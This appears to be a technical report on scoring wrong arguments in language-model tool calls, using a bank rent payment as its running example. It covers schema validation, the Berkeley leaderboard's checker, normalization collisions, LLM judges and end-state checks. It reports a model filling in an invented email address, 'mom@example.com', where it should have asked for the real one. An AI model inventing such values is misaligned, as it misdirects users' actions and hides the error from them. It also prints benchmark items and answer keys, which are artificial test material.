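# Scoring wrong arguments in language model tool calls

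## What a tool call is and how its arguments go wrong

A language model produces text, so it can describe a bank transfer but needs other software to carry it out. It usually requests the action through a tool call, a structured message that names a function and supplies values for its arguments, which are named inputs such as the account to pay or the amount. Developers also call this "function calling" or "tool use". Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, treat these as two names for one ability and consider it essential for agents, meaning models that act on a user's behalf, often over many steps.

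A model can pick the right function and still do damage because one argument is wrong. A date in an unusual format may only cause an error message, while a wrong account number can send money to a stranger. Many tests of tool calling mark a call only as right or wrong. To build a scorer that distinguishes such cases, we first need to know what happens between a user's request and its effect.

### From a request to a payment

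Suppose a bank customer types "Pay Dana Ruiz $1,250 on 1 March, memo March rent" to the bank's assistant in December 2026. The assistant is a language model, and the bank's developers have given it a payment function, `send_payment`, with five arguments: `payee_account`, `amount`, `currency`, `date` and `memo`.

The developers describe the function to the model in a schema, which is the tool's declaration of which arguments exist, what types they have and which of them a call must include. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, has them write it in JSON Schema, a standard vocabulary for describing data in JSON, the plain-text notation that much web software uses to exchange records. The argument part of the schema for `send_payment` might look like this:

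```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "payee_account": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{8}$"},
    "amount": {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0},
    "currency": {"type": "string", "enum": ["USD", "EUR", "GBP"]},
    "date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
    "memo": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 80}
  },
  "required": ["payee_account", "amount", "currency", "date"],
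  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The account number is a string of exactly eight digits, the amount is a number above zero, the currency is one of three codes, and the date is a string in the order year, month, day. A call must include all four. The memo is optional free text of up to 80 characters, and the last line forbids any argument the schema does not list.

The exchange then runs as follows:

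1. The application sends the model the customer's request together with the schema.
2. The model replies with a tool call.
3. The application validates the call, which means that it checks the arguments against the schema.
4. If the call passes, the application executes it by handing the values to the payment system.
5. The application returns the result to the model: a confirmation, or an error message.
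6. The model answers the customer, or makes another call.

OpenAI describes much the same sequence in five steps but leaves out validation, which developers have to add themselves. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request, and the developer's code (or, for some tools, the provider's servers) runs the operation. Only the application or the payment system behind it can therefore stop a bad value from costing the customer money.

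For Dana Ruiz's rent, the model should produce this call:

```
send_payment(
  payee_account = "40718823",
  amount = 1250,
  currency = "USD",
  date = "2027-03-01",
  memo = "March rent"
)
```

This is the reference call, the call that a scorer accepts as correct, though some requests have more than one. The model copies only the memo unchanged from the customer's message. It can make a mistake in any of the other arguments, because it has to remove the dollar sign and comma from the amount, infer the currency, supply the year, and find the account number, which an earlier lookup of the customer's saved payees had returned.

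### Four faulty versions of the call

Each version below differs from the reference call in one argument. The last column applies if the bank has switched on every check its schema allows.

| Argument | Reference call | Faulty call | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| `date` | "2027-03-01" | "03/01/2027" | Rejects the call |
| `memo` | "March rent" | "Rent for March" | Runs it |
| `amount` | 1250 | 12500 | Runs it |
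| `payee_account` | "40718823" | "40718832" | Runs it |

The date is the only one of the four that the software can stop, and only if the check on `format` is turned on. *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2022) requires validators to leave this check off by default unless the schema's author has opted into a stricter vocabulary. The keyword began largely as information for people reading the schema. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for jsonschema, a Python validator, describes it as a stumbling block for new users, who wonder why invalid dates seem to pass. With the check off, the validator accepts "03/01/2027" as a string, and it goes through to the payment system. A system that expects the month first will pay on 1 March, but one that expects the day first will pay on 3 January, eight weeks early.

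The reworded memo, which Dana Ruiz will understand, passes because the schema requires only text of a certain length. The amount passes because 12,500 is a number above zero. The bank could catch this error by adding a `maximum` of 10,000, but the limit would also block a customer who wanted to pay 12,500. It would still accept a wrong amount below the limit, such as 2,150.

In the last version, the model has swapped the final two digits of the account number, producing another customer's account number. The number has eight digits, so it fits the pattern, and it would also pass a check that the account exists. The call doesn't contain the payee's name, so the payment system has nothing to compare the number with. Wright and colleagues state that even full format checking covers only syntax, and that nobody should expect a validator to look up what a value identifies.

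### Kinds of argument error

Four terms cover most of what can go wrong with an argument.

A **missing argument** is one that the call needed but does not contain. If the schema requires it, as with `amount`, the validator catches the omission. If the schema makes it optional, as with `memo`, the call runs, and the customer's rent payment arrives without the note they asked for.

A **wrong type** is a value whose data type doesn't match the schema, such as the string "1,250" where `amount` has to be a number. The validator catches this too, and the check doesn't depend on what the customer meant.

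A **formatting slip** is an argument that has the intended meaning but is in a form that the tool or the scorer does not accept. The date is a slip because the tool rejects it. The tool accepts the memo, which is a slip only if the scorer requires the exact words "March rent".

A **wrong value** is an argument that is valid under the schema but means something the user did not ask for. The amount of 12,500 and the swapped account number are both wrong values.

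An argument error is a formatting slip if the meaning stays the same and a wrong value if it changes, so spelling is a poor guide to which one it is. "Rent for March" has few characters in the same positions as "March rent", but the difference is harmless. "40718832" has the same eight digits as the right account number but belongs to a different person. The distinction can also depend on the system that receives the call. The date, for example, is a formatting slip in one bank's software but a wrong value in another's if that software reads the day first and carries out the call.

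When the application rejects a call, it sends an error message back to the model, which can correct the date and try again before any money moves. But if the application accepts a call with a wrong value, it returns an ordinary confirmation. The model then tells the customer that the payment is on its way, and nothing in the exchange shows either of them that there was an error.

Developers have good ways to prevent structural errors. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls follow the schema reliably, and recommends leaving it on. Developers must then list every argument as required, but can let optional ones be null. Strict mode should prevent most missing arguments and wrong types, but it can't prevent a wrong value of the right type, such as an amount that is ten times too large.

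The published counts are consistent with this, although they come from different tasks and use different categories. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) examines calls that depend on one another over several steps. Its software logs every call, argument and returned value, then sorts each failure by checking, in order, whether the function exists, whether the number of inputs is right, whether the model already had the value it tried to use, and whether that value was correct. Across seven sets of results, a wrong number of inputs accounts for 0 to 0.9 percent, and an incorrect value for 17.9 to 33.2 percent. The paper's "incorrect value" is narrower than this report's "wrong value" because it covers only values that were already available from the task or from earlier calls, such as the wrong number taken from a list of saved payees.

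Formatting errors have also been common, at least in older models. *TAPS* (2025) reports a hand inspection of 100 predictions per model. Over 25 percent of those from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, had problems such as wrongly converted dates and times. This figure is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. In the same inspection, models also used an argument name from one function in a call to another, writing `city` where the documentation had `location`. Strict mode now addresses this structural error.

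Some published lists of errors group slips with wrong values. *ToolCritic* (Hamad, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts tool-use mistakes in conversation into eight types, and one of these, errors in required arguments, ranges from typos to values that contradict the user's instructions. In the paper's example, a traveller wants a bus from Vancouver to Seattle and the model searches for one leaving Tacoma. A misspelt "Vancuver" would fall into the same type. The grouping does little harm when the aim is to help the model fix the call, as it is in the paper, because the feedback to the model also describes the particular mistake. However, a count of errors by type would not show how many were wrong values rather than slips.

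### Benchmarks, answer keys and pass rates

Developers compare models on benchmarks. *BetterBench* (2024), a study of benchmark quality, adopts a definition of a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a community of researchers shares as a way to compare methods. For tool calls, the dataset is a list of requests with their schemas, and the metric is a rule for scoring the model's calls. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard is the best known of these benchmarks, and Patil and colleagues, who built it, describe it as the de facto standard.

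Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, which adapts part of the leaderboard for a UK government testing framework, shows one item in full. A user has a die that lands on six 60 percent of the time and asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The schema describes a function, `calc_binomial_probability`, with three required arguments: the number of trials, the number of successes and the probability of success. The reference call, labeled "ground_truth", is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. The reference calls for all the items make up the answer key.

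An item like this is easy to score because all three arguments are numbers and each has one right value. The rent payment is harder to score because its memo has many acceptable wordings and the answer key may contain only one. Keys can also be wrong. In the bus example, Hamad and colleagues' key lists Seattle as the departure city, although the traveller is leaving from Vancouver.

The grader is the part of a benchmark that compares a model's work with the key. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as logic that scores some aspect of performance, and calls a single attempt at a task a "trial". Models' behavior varies between attempts, so testers often run several trials of each task. In the simplest arrangement, each trial either passes or fails, and the pass rate is the share that pass. *New Report*, a summary of work on test statistics from the US National Institute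 of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that evaluators often publish a single figure of this sort, the proportion of correct outputs across the benchmark's items.

The strictest common rule is exact match, under which a call passes only if the function and every argument equal an accepted value. All four faulty versions of the rent payment score zero under this rule, so the one with the reworded memo, which did what the customer wanted, scores the same as the payment to another customer's account. A more lenient grader would accept the reworded memo and perhaps the date, but it would still score overpaying Dana Ruiz by $11,250 the same as paying someone else.

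Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (March 2026) objects that standard accuracy metrics treat all failures as equivalent, from results in the wrong format to deleted production databases and unauthorized purchases. The researchers had tested 14 leading models, and on a customer-service benchmark they used a language model to check the full record of each conversation against rules such as correct transaction amounts. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations across all the models, which the accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

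Suppose two assistants each handle 100 payment requests and fail on four, so both have a pass rate of 96 percent. The first writes four dates in the wrong format, and the bank's software rejects those payments. The second sends four payments to the wrong people. The pass rate doesn't reflect that the second assistant's errors are more serious.

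## Comparing argument values with a reference answer

A scorer has to detect errors before it can treat a payment to a stranger as worse than a badly written date. Scorers usually do this by comparing each argument in the model's call with the value in the answer key. A comparison that is too strict rejects correct calls (**false fails**), and one that is too loose accepts incorrect calls (**false passes**). Using the same strictness for every argument can't avoid both, because a difference that doesn't matter in a memo can identify a different person when it occurs in an account number.

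### How the Berkeley leaderboard matches a call

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard scores single calls with a method that Patil and colleagues call abstract syntax tree evaluation. An abstract syntax tree is the structure that a parser builds from a line of code. It holds the function's name and each argument with its value, and it leaves out details such as spacing. The scorer compares this structure with the answer key and never has to run the function, so the method can cover thousands of functions. *Switchcraft* (2026), a Microsoft paper on sending each request to the cheapest model that can handle it, also rules out running the calls, since that would mean implementing every tool. (For tasks that take several turns, the leaderboard compares the records that the calls leave behind.)

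The exact rules are in the code. Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on language models, contains a port of the parser and checker from version 3 of the leaderboard. It handles a call written in Python style like this:

1. The parser turns the model's text into a function name and a set of named arguments. It works out simple arithmetic, so `amount = 1000 + 250` becomes 1250. It drops any plain value that has no name in front of it, so a call that gives "40718823" without writing `payee_account =` will fail at step 3. Text that is not valid code fails here.
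2. The function name must equal the expected name exactly.
3. Every argument that the schema lists as required must be present.
4. The call fails if it contains an argument that is absent from the schema or from the answer key.
5. Each value must have the type that the schema declares. A whole number can stand in for a decimal one, but the string "1250" can't stand in for the number 1250.
6. Each value must equal one of the accepted values in the key. Numbers must be exactly equal, and lists must have the same items in the same order. The checker simplifies strings before it compares them.
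7. If the call leaves out an optional argument that appears in the key, it fails unless the key marks the omission as acceptable.

The checker runs steps 4 to 6 on one argument at a time and stops at the first failure. A call with both a wrong account number and a badly formatted date therefore gets only one error label, for whichever the model wrote first. *Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the same error labels in its benchmark logs, which include runs of version 4, so the checks seem to have carried over to that version.

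For the payment to Dana Ruiz, an answer key in this format could look like this:

```json
{
  "send_payment": {
    "payee_account": ["40718823"],
    "amount": [1250],
    "currency": ["USD"],
    "date": ["2027-03-01"],
    "memo": ["March rent", "Rent for March"]
  }
}
```

Each argument has a list of accepted values. An empty string in the list for `memo` would mean the model could leave the memo out, but this customer asked for one. With this key, the reworded memo passes, while the wrong amount, the wrong account and the date in the wrong format all fail. Lists of accepted values are a safe way to reduce false fails because a person has approved each entry, but that person has to think of every entry in advance. For example, "Rent, March 2027" would fail, although Dana Ruiz would understand it just as well.

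When a request needs several calls, the checker requires the right number of calls and a separate match for each reference call, in any order. In an example from *Switchcraft*, a user wants the sales tax on purchases in three cities. None of the three calls depends on another, so every order is correct.

### All-or-nothing scoring and category weights

A call passes only if every argument passes, and *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) describes the same all-or-nothing principle for requests that need several calls. Small error rates therefore add up. Suppose a model gets each of the five payment arguments right 99 percent of the time, and suppose the errors are independent of one another. The share of calls with no error is

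0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.951

or 95.1 percent. A request that needs three such calls has 15 arguments, and the model would complete 86.0 percent of those requests. To get 99 percent of single payments right, it would need about 99.8 percent accuracy on each argument.

Errors are often not independent. A model that misreads a request may get several arguments wrong in the same call, so the same number of errors affects fewer calls. With 99 percent accuracy on each of five arguments, the share of correct calls can be anywhere from 95 percent, if no two errors fall in the same call, to 99 percent, if they always fall together. The pass rate for calls therefore cannot be calculated from the accuracy for arguments, or the reverse, without knowing how the errors cluster.

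*Switchcraft* defends the strict rule by arguing that a single incorrect argument can have consequences, which seems right for payments. Partial credit for the share of correct arguments would give 80 percent to a payment that has the right amount, currency, date and memo but goes to the wrong recipient. It would give the same score to a payment whose only error is a reworded memo that the reference answer doesn't list, so it is a poor measure of how much harm an error does.

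The leaderboard does use weights, but it applies them to whole groups of tests. In version 4's overall score, agentic tasks count for 40 percent, multi-turn tasks for 30 percent and three other groups for 10 percent each. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the documentation for the official evaluation software, lists web search, memory management and sensitivity to format as the agentic additions in version 4. The weights reflect how much each kind of task should influence the ranking and don't account for the consequences of a mistake. If the rent payment belonged to one of the 10 percent groups, a payment to the wrong person would lower the score by as much as a misspelt name in the same group. That whole group would also count for only a quarter as much as the agentic tasks.

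### What tolerant matching lets through

Before the checker in Llama Stack compares two strings, it converts them to lower case and deletes spaces, commas, full stops, slashes, hyphens, underscores, asterisks and carets. It also turns single quotation marks into double ones. According to a comment in the code, the developers didn't want to mark a model's answer wrong for having "April 1 2024" where the reference answer has "April 1, 2024".

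This kind of clean-up, called normalization, keeps many formatting slips from counting as errors, but it can also make two different values identical. The first pair below comes from the comment in the code, and the others are made up to show the problem.

| Value in the key | Value in the call | Both become | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "April 1, 2024" | "April 1 2024" | april12024 | Yes |
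| "Flat 1/12" | "Flat 11/2" | flat112 | No, a different flat |
| "INV-20-13" | "INV-201-3" | inv2013 | No, a different invoice |
| "1/12/2026" | "11/2/2026" | 1122026 | No, months apart |
| "12.50" | "1,250" | 1250 | No, 100 times as much |
| "-500" | "500" | 500 | No, the opposite sign |

The last two pairs matter only if the schema declares the amount as a string, because the checker compares numbers without any clean-up. But developers commonly store invoice numbers, flat numbers and dates as strings. A model probably won't often move a slash by one place, so these false passes may be rare, but when they occur the scorer can count a delivery to the wrong flat as a success.

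Ignoring capitalization carries a similar risk. In some systems, "aB3x" and "Ab3X" identify two different records, and a checker that converts both to lower case treats them as the same.

The checker reads only each argument's type from the bank's schema and ignores the list of permitted currencies and the eight-digit pattern for accounts. If the model writes "usd" or "4071-8823", the tolerant rule passes the call. The bank's software would reject either value and the payment would fail, because the schema permits only "USD" and eight unbroken digits.

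The same clean-up doesn't resolve differences beyond case and punctuation. *Switchcraft* points out that "Illinois" and "IL" refer to the same state, so a correct evaluation should accept both. The paper found the leaderboard's checker significantly biased on every other benchmark it tried, and its developers built an improved version. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), human reviewers disagreed with version 4's verdict on 40 of 200 tasks, and exact matching was one of various reasons.

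A designer could make the clean-up more aggressive. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) considers this for SkillGuard, a monitor that looks for software changes that break an agent's stored procedures. SkillGuard uses separate rules for version numbers, package names, web addresses and other types of value. Its designers decided against stronger matching by meaning because it could create near-collisions between unrelated examples, and they preferred to keep false alarms low. Caution is even more important when scoring payments, because a collision between a wrong value and the reference would hide an error.

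Accepting values because they look similar is also unsafe. A common similarity measure finds the longest sequence of characters that two strings share in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides twice its length by the combined length of the strings. The account numbers "40718823" and "40718832" share a sequence of seven characters, so their similarity is 14/16, or 0.88. The memos "March rent" and "Rent for March" share only the five letters of "March", so their similarity is 10/24, or 0.42. A scorer that accepted anything above 0.8 would accept a payment to the wrong account and reject a harmless rewording of the memo.

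*RGFC* (2026) proposes evaluating calls in stages and combines a strict check with a similarity score. It compares arguments with the user's message instead of a reference call. To pass, a string must appear in the message as a whole word or phrase, regardless of capitalization. A number must match a number in the message, and every item in a list must pass separately. When a string fails, the method labels it "hard" drift if its similarity is below 0.6 and "soft" drift otherwise. If a user typed an account number and the model swapped the last two digits, the error would count as soft drift.

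Checking arguments against the message doesn't require anyone to write an answer key. However, *RGFC* excludes arguments that can't be checked this way, such as a stock ticker that the model infers from a company's name. The account number in the rent payment also comes from outside the message, so the check would skip the argument where an error can do the most damage.

### Rules for each type of argument

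The same difference can be harmless in one argument and serious in another, so the scorer needs a separate rule for each type of argument. The person who writes the schema usually knows each argument's type and can record it next to the argument's name.

| Type of argument | How to compare it | Accept as the same | Reject as different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Character by character | "40718823" and "40718823" | "40718823" and "40718832" |
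| Amount | Convert to one unit, then require equality | 1,250 dollars and 125,000 cents | 1,250 dollars and 1,250 euros |
| Date | Parse, then compare calendar dates | "2027-03-01" and "1 March 2027" | 1 March and 3 January |
| Fixed choice | Exactly, from the schema's list | "USD" and "USD" | "USD" and "EUR" |
| Free text | By meaning, with exact names and numbers | "March rent" and "Rent for March" | "Invoice 4471" and "Invoice 4417" |

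Identifiers include account numbers, booking references, email addresses and file names. The scorer should clean up an identifier only in ways that the receiving system is known to. If the bank's software deletes spaces from account numbers, the scorer can delete them too. If it doesn't, the software will reject "4071 8823", and the scorer should record a formatting slip.

A scorer needs to know the unit of each amount. The bank's `amount` is in dollars, but some payment systems take whole cents, where 1250 would mean $12.50. The scorer should compare `amount` and `currency` as a pair and convert between units only when the rate is fixed, as it is between dollars and cents. It shouldn't convert dollars to euros, because the exchange rate changes. After any conversion, amounts of money must be exactly equal. A measured quantity can have a small tolerance, because five pounds is 2.268 kilograms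 and a model may reasonably write 2.27.

Dates are harder because the same string, such as "03/01/2027", can have two meanings. The scorer should parse dates in the tool's format before comparing them. If the format is unknown, the scorer should flag the date as ambiguous rather than guess. Times also need a time zone. Midnight at the start of 1 March in London is 7 p.m. on 28 February in New York, so a payment scheduled in one time zone can have the wrong date in the other.

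Free text can have the loosest matching rule, but it may contain an identifier. "Payment for invoice 4471" and "Invoice 4471 payment" mean the same thing, but a memo with 4417 instead could lead a company to credit the wrong bill. A reasonable approach is to extract the numbers and names from both texts, compare them exactly, and compare the remaining words more loosely.

When an argument is a list, the scoring method has to specify whether order matters. The order of people invited to a meeting usually doesn't, so the scorer can sort both lists before comparing them. But suppose a shopping tool takes a list of items and a separate list of quantities, and the reference call is for three bottles of olive oil and one bag of rice. If the scorer sorts each list separately, it will accept a call for one bottle and three bags. It has to pair each item with its quantity before sorting.

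The comparison is also more useful with three possible results instead of two: the value matches in the form the tool needs, it has the right meaning in the wrong form (a formatting error), or it has a different meaning (a wrong value). A two-way result loses the distinction between formatting errors and wrong values at the only step where the scorer has both values to compare.

*Forethought* (2026) applied a similar distinction by hand. Its three annotators spent about 89 hours reviewing failures on version 4 of the Berkeley leaderboard. One reason they overturned failures was that the benchmark had penalized only surface formatting. They upheld a failure if the model had taken an unrequested action with real side effects. The criterion is sensible, but *Forethought* doesn't claim that the annotators were independent of the system under test, so its corrected scores should be treated with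 some caution.

### Two errors with the same mark

Diao and colleagues reproduce two failures from version 4 of the leaderboard that show what a scorer loses without such rules. Both calls came from Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025. In the first, the user asked about the tennis player Serena Williams, and the model misspelled her name as "Serrena Williams". In the second, the user's shopping request included "a five pound bag of rice". The tool took the number of each item as an argument, and the model entered 5 for the rice, which ordered five items instead of one five-pound bag.

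The leaderboard's checker correctly marked both calls "false" under its rules, because neither value was in the key. But they are different kinds of error. The player's name is still recognizable with the extra letter. A search service that tolerates typos would probably find the right person, and a stricter one would probably return nothing, in which case the model could correct the name. The rice order is valid in every respect that software can check, so a shop would accept it, charge for it and deliver the wrong amount.

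Tolerant string matching wouldn't separate the two errors. The checker's clean-up removes punctuation and capitals but not an extra letter, so "Serrena" fails with or without it. A similarity score would accept the name, but if the designer also accepted numbers close to the reference, it might accept the wrong quantity of rice as well. With a rule for each type, a scorer would fail the quantity because it is a count and has to be exact. It would judge the name by how the tool uses it, treating the misspelling as probably harmless in a search for match results but as an error on a plane ticket, where the name has to agree with a passport.

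The checker labels each failure by data type, regardless of the mistake's consequences. A wrong string gets one code and a wrong list gets another.

In another of Diao and colleagues' examples, a user wanted a rental car at 10 in the morning, and Qwen3-8B wrote "10:00 AM" where the tool required "10:00" in 24-hour form. A time parser would convert both values to the same time, and it could record a formatting error without treating the pickup time as wrong. The leaderboard's string comparison can't do this, because one value still ends in "am" after the clean-up.

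### Using a model to judge equivalence

No list of rules covers every pair of values that mean the same thing, so many developers use a second language model, usually called a judge, to decide whether the two calls are equivalent. A judge can accept "Rent, March 2027" in place of "March rent" without a rule for that pair, but it may also accept a wrong value because it looks plausible.

*PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by giving the judge a reference answer that people have checked. The benchmark has 3,000 requests in Chinese for 63 tools. The model should make one or more calls in 2,500 of them and none in the other 500. To build the answer key, several models propose complete calls, and software checks each proposal against the schema and then runs it on a real service. Evaluators score the arguments and the returned result, and people verify the finished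 items. Calls that fit the schema and run without error can still fail to do what the user wanted. When Xu and colleagues removed the check on the content of the results, the false positive rate rose from 0 to 78 percent.

The judge, GPT-5.2, receives the model's calls, the reference calls and the user's request. It works in three stages:

1. It matches tools by their exact names and records any that appear on only one side.
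2. It sets aside pairs in which either call has no arguments.
3. For each remaining pair, it decides whether the arguments mean the same, and gives a verdict of 0 or 1 with a short reason.

The reference calls are the only standard. The judge can use the request to decide whether two values are equivalent, but it is instructed not to add requirements or replace the reference with its own idea of a good answer. It accepts aliases, differences in format and equivalent ways of writing a number. It is strict about time, so it rejects a range of dates where the reference has a single day. A request passes only if the model called every required tool with correct arguments.

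Xu and colleagues then sort the failures into missed calls, unnecessary calls and parameter errors. They divide parameter errors into wrong times, missing arguments and other incorrect values. The table shows their results as percentages of the 2,500 requests that needed a call.

| Model | Fully correct | Missed call | Parameter error | Wrong time | Missing argument | Incorrect value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
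| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.6 | 14.0 | 18.5 | 9.4 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0 | 17.7 | 17.4 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.9 | 18.3 | 18.8 | 9.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.8 | 24.3 | 20.9 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 33.7 | 17.1 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 3.7 |

Newer models have overtaken all five, but the errors are still informative. Wrong times are the most common parameter error for every model, which is a good reason to give dates their own rule. The scores depend heavily on the mix of requests. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 67.6 percent of the original set but 82.3 percent of a version with more easy requests, and no model completed more than 10.8 percent of the hard ones.

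GPT-5.4 has the lowest rate of parameter errors in the table, but it missed a required call in a third of the requests and so had fewer chances to get an argument wrong. Of the requests in which it made all the required calls, 25.8 percent had a parameter error, compared with 21.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer who compares models on their arguments should divide the number of parameter errors by the number of calls each model made.

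PluginEval's judge still returns only 0 or 1 for each pair, so a wrong time gets the same score whether it leads to a weather forecast for the wrong day or a payment eight weeks early. The error classes show where a model fails, but they don't rank the failures. Human reviewers agreed with most of the judge's decisions and disagreed most often on parameter errors.

Other judges use different rules. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, instructs a model to apply the Berkeley leaderboard's standards. Function names must match exactly, including capitals, and a call with extra arguments fails. The judge may ignore capitals in ordinary strings but not in identifiers, a distinction the leaderboard's own code doesn't make. The judge is also more lenient in that it can accept a number written as a string. Whether it should depends on the tool. The bank's software, for example, would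 reject "1250" in quotation marks.

*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) instructs its judge to accept paraphrases, standard aliases and clear abbreviations, and to ignore differences in capitalization, punctuation and minor formatting. These instructions suit the answers to questions they were written for, because a person who reads "NYC" knows which city it means. A developer who used them to score tool calls would be assuming that the software receiving the call accepts the same variations a person would understand.

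### When equivalence is unsafe for a destination

*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that can treat "NYC" and "New York" as equivalent. This is right for a weather forecast or a restaurant search, where requiring an exact match would wrongly fail a correct argument.

Treating two names as equivalent is less safe when the argument determines where money, goods, a message or a traveller will go. "New York" can be a city or a state. In a flight search, "NYC" covers several airports, while a booking tool may turn "New York" into just one of them. *Switchcraft*'s example of "Chicago" and "CHI" has the same limit. The two are interchangeable in a sales-tax calculation, but Chicago has more than one airport, and a driver sent to the wrong one will miss the passenger.

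Two names for a destination are equivalent only if the tool resolves them to the same single record. A scorer can test this by looking up both values in the tool's directory of cities, airports or payees and comparing the identifiers. If the lookups return different records, or if either returns several, the scorer shouldn't accept the values as equivalent, however similar they seem to a judge. For Dana Ruiz, the scorer should compare account numbers, never names, because the customer may have saved both "Dana Ruiz" and "D. Ruiz", who could be one person with two accounts or two members of a family.

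A judge's general knowledge is also likely to be weakest on obscure names, where a lookup is most useful. Greenstein and colleagues observe that generated test data tends to repeat popular values, such as Apple's stock ticker, AAPL. They conjecture that models can turn a well-known company's name into its ticker but may fail with obscure ones unless they have a lookup tool. If so, a model used as a judge may have the same gap. Its good record on famous cities and companies would then be weak evidence of how well it judges a small supplier or a village that shares its name with others.

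An invented destination can look especially convincing. In another of Diao and colleagues' cases, a user asked an assistant to email Mom at her actual address but didn't supply it. Qwen3-8B filled in "mom@example.com". This looks like an email address and appears to fit the request, so a judge that checked only whether the call matched the user's intention might accept it. The correct response was to ask for the address, as a model that the researchers had trained further did. A judge that compared the call with a reference answer would have caught the error, because the reference contains no call.

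A scorer for the bank should therefore compare the account number, amount, currency and date by fixed rules, and fail the call if any of them doesn't match. It can send the memo to a judge if the wording isn't in the key. The judge decides only whether Dana Ruiz would understand it, so a mistake by the judge can't cause a payment to the wrong account to pass.

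## Checking the records a call leaves behind

Comparing arguments one by one works best when a request has a single right call. Many requests can go several ways. To pay Dana Ruiz, an agent might search the saved payees by name or read the whole list, and it might ask the customer a question first. An **end-state check** ignores the route and scores the records that exist once the calls have run. It works in four steps:

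1. The tester builds a simulated service, such as a bank, with a database in a known starting state.
2. The agent handles the request, and its calls change the database.
3. The scorer resets a second copy of the database to the same starting state and runs the reference calls on it.
4. The scorer compares the two databases, and the agent passes if they match.

*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls this "final-state evaluation". *EgoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that also work from video, compares final states using hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a database's contents, and almost any change to the contents changes the hash. Hashes are quick to compare, but they show only that two databases differ. A scorer that compares record by record takes more work to build, but it can show that the payee of one payment has changed.

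### τ-bench and τ²-bench

The customer-service software company Sierra introduced this method for conversational agents in 2024 with τ-bench. A second language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline and follows instructions that the agent can't see. The agent must follow a written policy and can call functions that read and change the shop's or airline's database. When the conversation ends, the database must match the one that the reference calls produce.

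Some of what a customer wants never reaches the database. If a customer asks how much a refund will come to, the right answer changes no record. The task's author therefore lists any facts that the agent has to state, and the scorer searches the agent's messages for them. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the score is their product:

score = database check × communication check

An agent that sets up the rent payment correctly but never gives the customer the total they asked for scores 1 for the payment and 0 for the missing total, so its final score is 1 × 0 = 0. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes the same two conditions for the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench.

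*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps both checks and adds three more. Status assertions test for a particular condition in the final records, such as an active phone service. Natural-language assertions test the conversation against a description, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". Action matching checks whether every reference call is among the calls the agent and the customer made. Whoever writes a task chooses which of the five checks apply to it.

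The new telecom tasks use only status assertions. The simulated customer has tools too, and the agent may have to talk them through turning off airplane mode on a simulated phone. Barres and colleagues build each task from functions that create a fault, fix it and test the result. Software then confirms that the tests fail before the full fix and pass after it.

An assertion covers only what its author thought to test. Suppose the bank's scorer asserts that a payment of $1,250 to account 40718823 exists for 1 March. An agent that makes this payment and also sends $1,250 to a stranger will pass. Comparing the whole database would catch the extra payment, but it would also fail an agent that made only the correct payment and worded the memo differently.

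Other benchmarks combine the two approaches. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final records with a target state in all 507 of its business cases and adds a pass-or-fail rubric for the agent's final response in 30 of them. It multiplies the results of all the checks, so failing one check fails the case.

### How the Berkeley leaderboard compares states

The multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard runs the same kind of comparison after every user message instead of once at the end. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, read the checker's code in the March 2026 release. It simulates eight services, among them a file system, a trading account and a travel agency, and a turn has to meet two conditions:

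- Every service has the same public attributes as its counterpart in the reference run. The checker skips attributes that the code marks as private.
- Every result that the reference calls returned in that turn appears somewhere among the results the model has obtained so far.

The second condition covers requests for information, such as looking up a share price, because they do not change the records. EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, a guide to running the tests, adds that a model fails if it takes more than 20 steps in one turn.

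*Switchcraft* points out that the leaderboard passes a conversation only if every turn passes, so correcting a mistake in a later turn doesn't change the result. Suppose the agent pays the wrong account, the customer notices, and the agent corrects the payment in its next turn. The agent has already failed under the leaderboard's rule, but it can still pass under τ-bench's, where only the final database matters. If the agent notices and corrects the mistake before the turn ends, it can pass under both.

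Under the leaderboard's rule, a model that keeps calling tools after finishing a task can fail a turn it had already solved, because the checker also executes the extra calls and one of them may change a record. *Switchcraft* ran part of these tests and found that all but one of its models kept calling tools until they reached the step limit.

### The rent payment in a simulated bank

In a simulated version of the bank, the reference call adds one scheduled payment of $1,250 to the database, to be sent to account 40718823 on 1 March 2027 with the memo "March rent". The table shows how a comparison of the full database would score six versions of the agent's work.

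| What the agent does | Difference from the reference records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the memo "Rent for March" | The memo | Fail |
| Enters 12500 as the amount | The amount | Fail |
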